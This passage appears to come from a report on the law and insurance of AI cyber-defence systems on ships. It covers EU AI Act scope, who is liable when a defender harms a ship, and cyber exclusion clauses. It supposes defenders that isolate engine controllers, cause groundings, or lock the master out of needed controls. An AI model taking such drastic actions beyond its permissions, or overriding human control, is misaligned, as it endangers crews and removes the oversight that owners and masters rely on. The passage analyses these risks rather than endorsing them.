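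A product that also balances electrical loads or controls a port's power supply would not be solely for cybersecurity. Even a pure security product could count as a safety component if it can switch off machinery, because the Act's definition includes parts whose failure endangers people or property. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not override its articles, and the EU's courts have not settled this point.

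The Act leaves marine equipment mainly to the EU's existing marine equipment law, and requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes future technical rules. The human oversight duty therefore does not directly apply to a defender built into such equipment. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not cover a purely naval defender.

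### Who may answer for a harmful action

No widely reported court case has decided who pays when an AI defender disables a ship. Under existing law, the answer can depend on which person or company chose the defender, set its permissions, ignored a warning or failed to take manual control. It can also depend on the country and the contracts.

Claimants usually pursue the shipowner first. In collision cases, they generally have to show fault. Cargo claims often depend on whether the carrier took proper care to make the ship seaworthy before the voyage. In *The Muncaster Castle* (1961), Britain's House of Lords held a carrier responsible for careless work by a competent repair company. By analogy, a carrier might be responsible if a contractor set up an AI defender badly and this made the ship unseaworthy.

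The same cargo rules often excuse a carrier for mistakes by the master, crew or other servants in navigating or managing the ship. These rules were written long before AI, and it is unclear whether this exception covers an AI defender that isolates a system by mistake. If it does not, the carrier might be liable for a software error that the rules would excuse if an engineer had made it.

Liability for oil pollution is stricter. In countries that follow the 1992 Civil Liability Convention, which do not include the US, a tanker's registered owner is liable without proof of fault. One exception covers damage caused wholly by someone else's deliberate act. If an intruder enters the machinery network and the defender helps cause a grounding by isolating the engine controller, the owner would struggle to show that the intruder wholly caused the resulting spill.

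**The master** could face blame for approving an obviously dangerous action or failing to respond to an alarm. But a master who did not know what the defender could do, or could not stop it, would have a strong defence. Under the international safety convention SOLAS, owners and others must not prevent the master from taking decisions necessary for safety. A defender that locks the master out of a needed control might cause the company to breach that rule.

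**The supplier** may be liable for a defective product, but contracts often limit what a business customer can recover. After the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike over about $500 million in losses. CrowdStrike argued that the contract limited its liability to a far smaller amount. In May 2025, a judge in Georgia allowed Delta to pursue most of its claims, including gross negligence, but did not decide whether CrowdStrike was liable.

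A new EU product liability law treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that suppliers place on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured sailor might be able to sue the supplier of an AI defender under this law, but a shipping company could not use it to recover the cost of repairing its ship.

**The security contractor** may be liable for careless setup or monitoring. A contractor that left a defender on default settings, as happened in some of the Coast Guard's 2025 tests, could have trouble showing that it took reasonable care. Its contract may cap the damages, though. A standard cybersecurity clause from the shipping association BIMCO limits each party's liability for breaking the clause to $100,000 unless the parties agree on another figure. The cap does not apply if gross negligence or wilful misconduct was the sole cause.

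A written record of who enabled each automatic action, and who received which warnings, would help settle these disputes. It would also show whether the owner had accepted a risk that the supplier advised against. A defender that attacks a third party's computer raises further problems under laws on unauthorised access.

### What insurers exclude

Marine insurance policies often exclude losses from cyberattacks. Two common London market clauses, CL380 and LMA5403, exclude losses caused directly or indirectly by using a computer "as a means for inflicting harm". A broader clause, LMA5402, also excludes losses from computer errors and malfunctions.

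In the following examples, a defender isolates the engine controller and the ship runs aground. The outcomes are based on likely readings of the clauses, and a court could decide differently.

| What led to the isolation | CL380 or LMA5403 | LMA5402 |
|---|---|---|
| A false alert with no attacker | The clause probably does not prevent payment | The insurer probably refuses |
| A false alert planted by an attacker | The insurer probably refuses | The insurer probably refuses |
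| A true alert about an intruder | The insurer can argue that the attack indirectly caused the grounding | The insurer probably refuses |

Under the narrower clauses, a grounding could be insured if the false alert that led to it was accidental, but not if an attacker planted it. A claim worth millions might depend on the defender's logs, which gives the owner another reason to protect them from tampering. Owners can sometimes buy back cyber cover, but they should ask whether it includes damage from the defender's own response.

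State involvement in an attack can also complicate an insurance claim. Ordinary hull insurance usually excludes acts of war, which owners insure separately, and the separate policy may have its own cyber exclusion. In 2023, a New Jersey appeals court ruled that war exclusions in the drug company Merck's property policies did not bar its claim for losses from NotPetya, malware that the US government had blamed on Russia. The ruling depended on those policies' wording and does not bind a court interpreting a ship's policy. Officials have not identified the attackers in the tanker campaign, so it could be hard even to establish which insurer should handle a claim for those ships.
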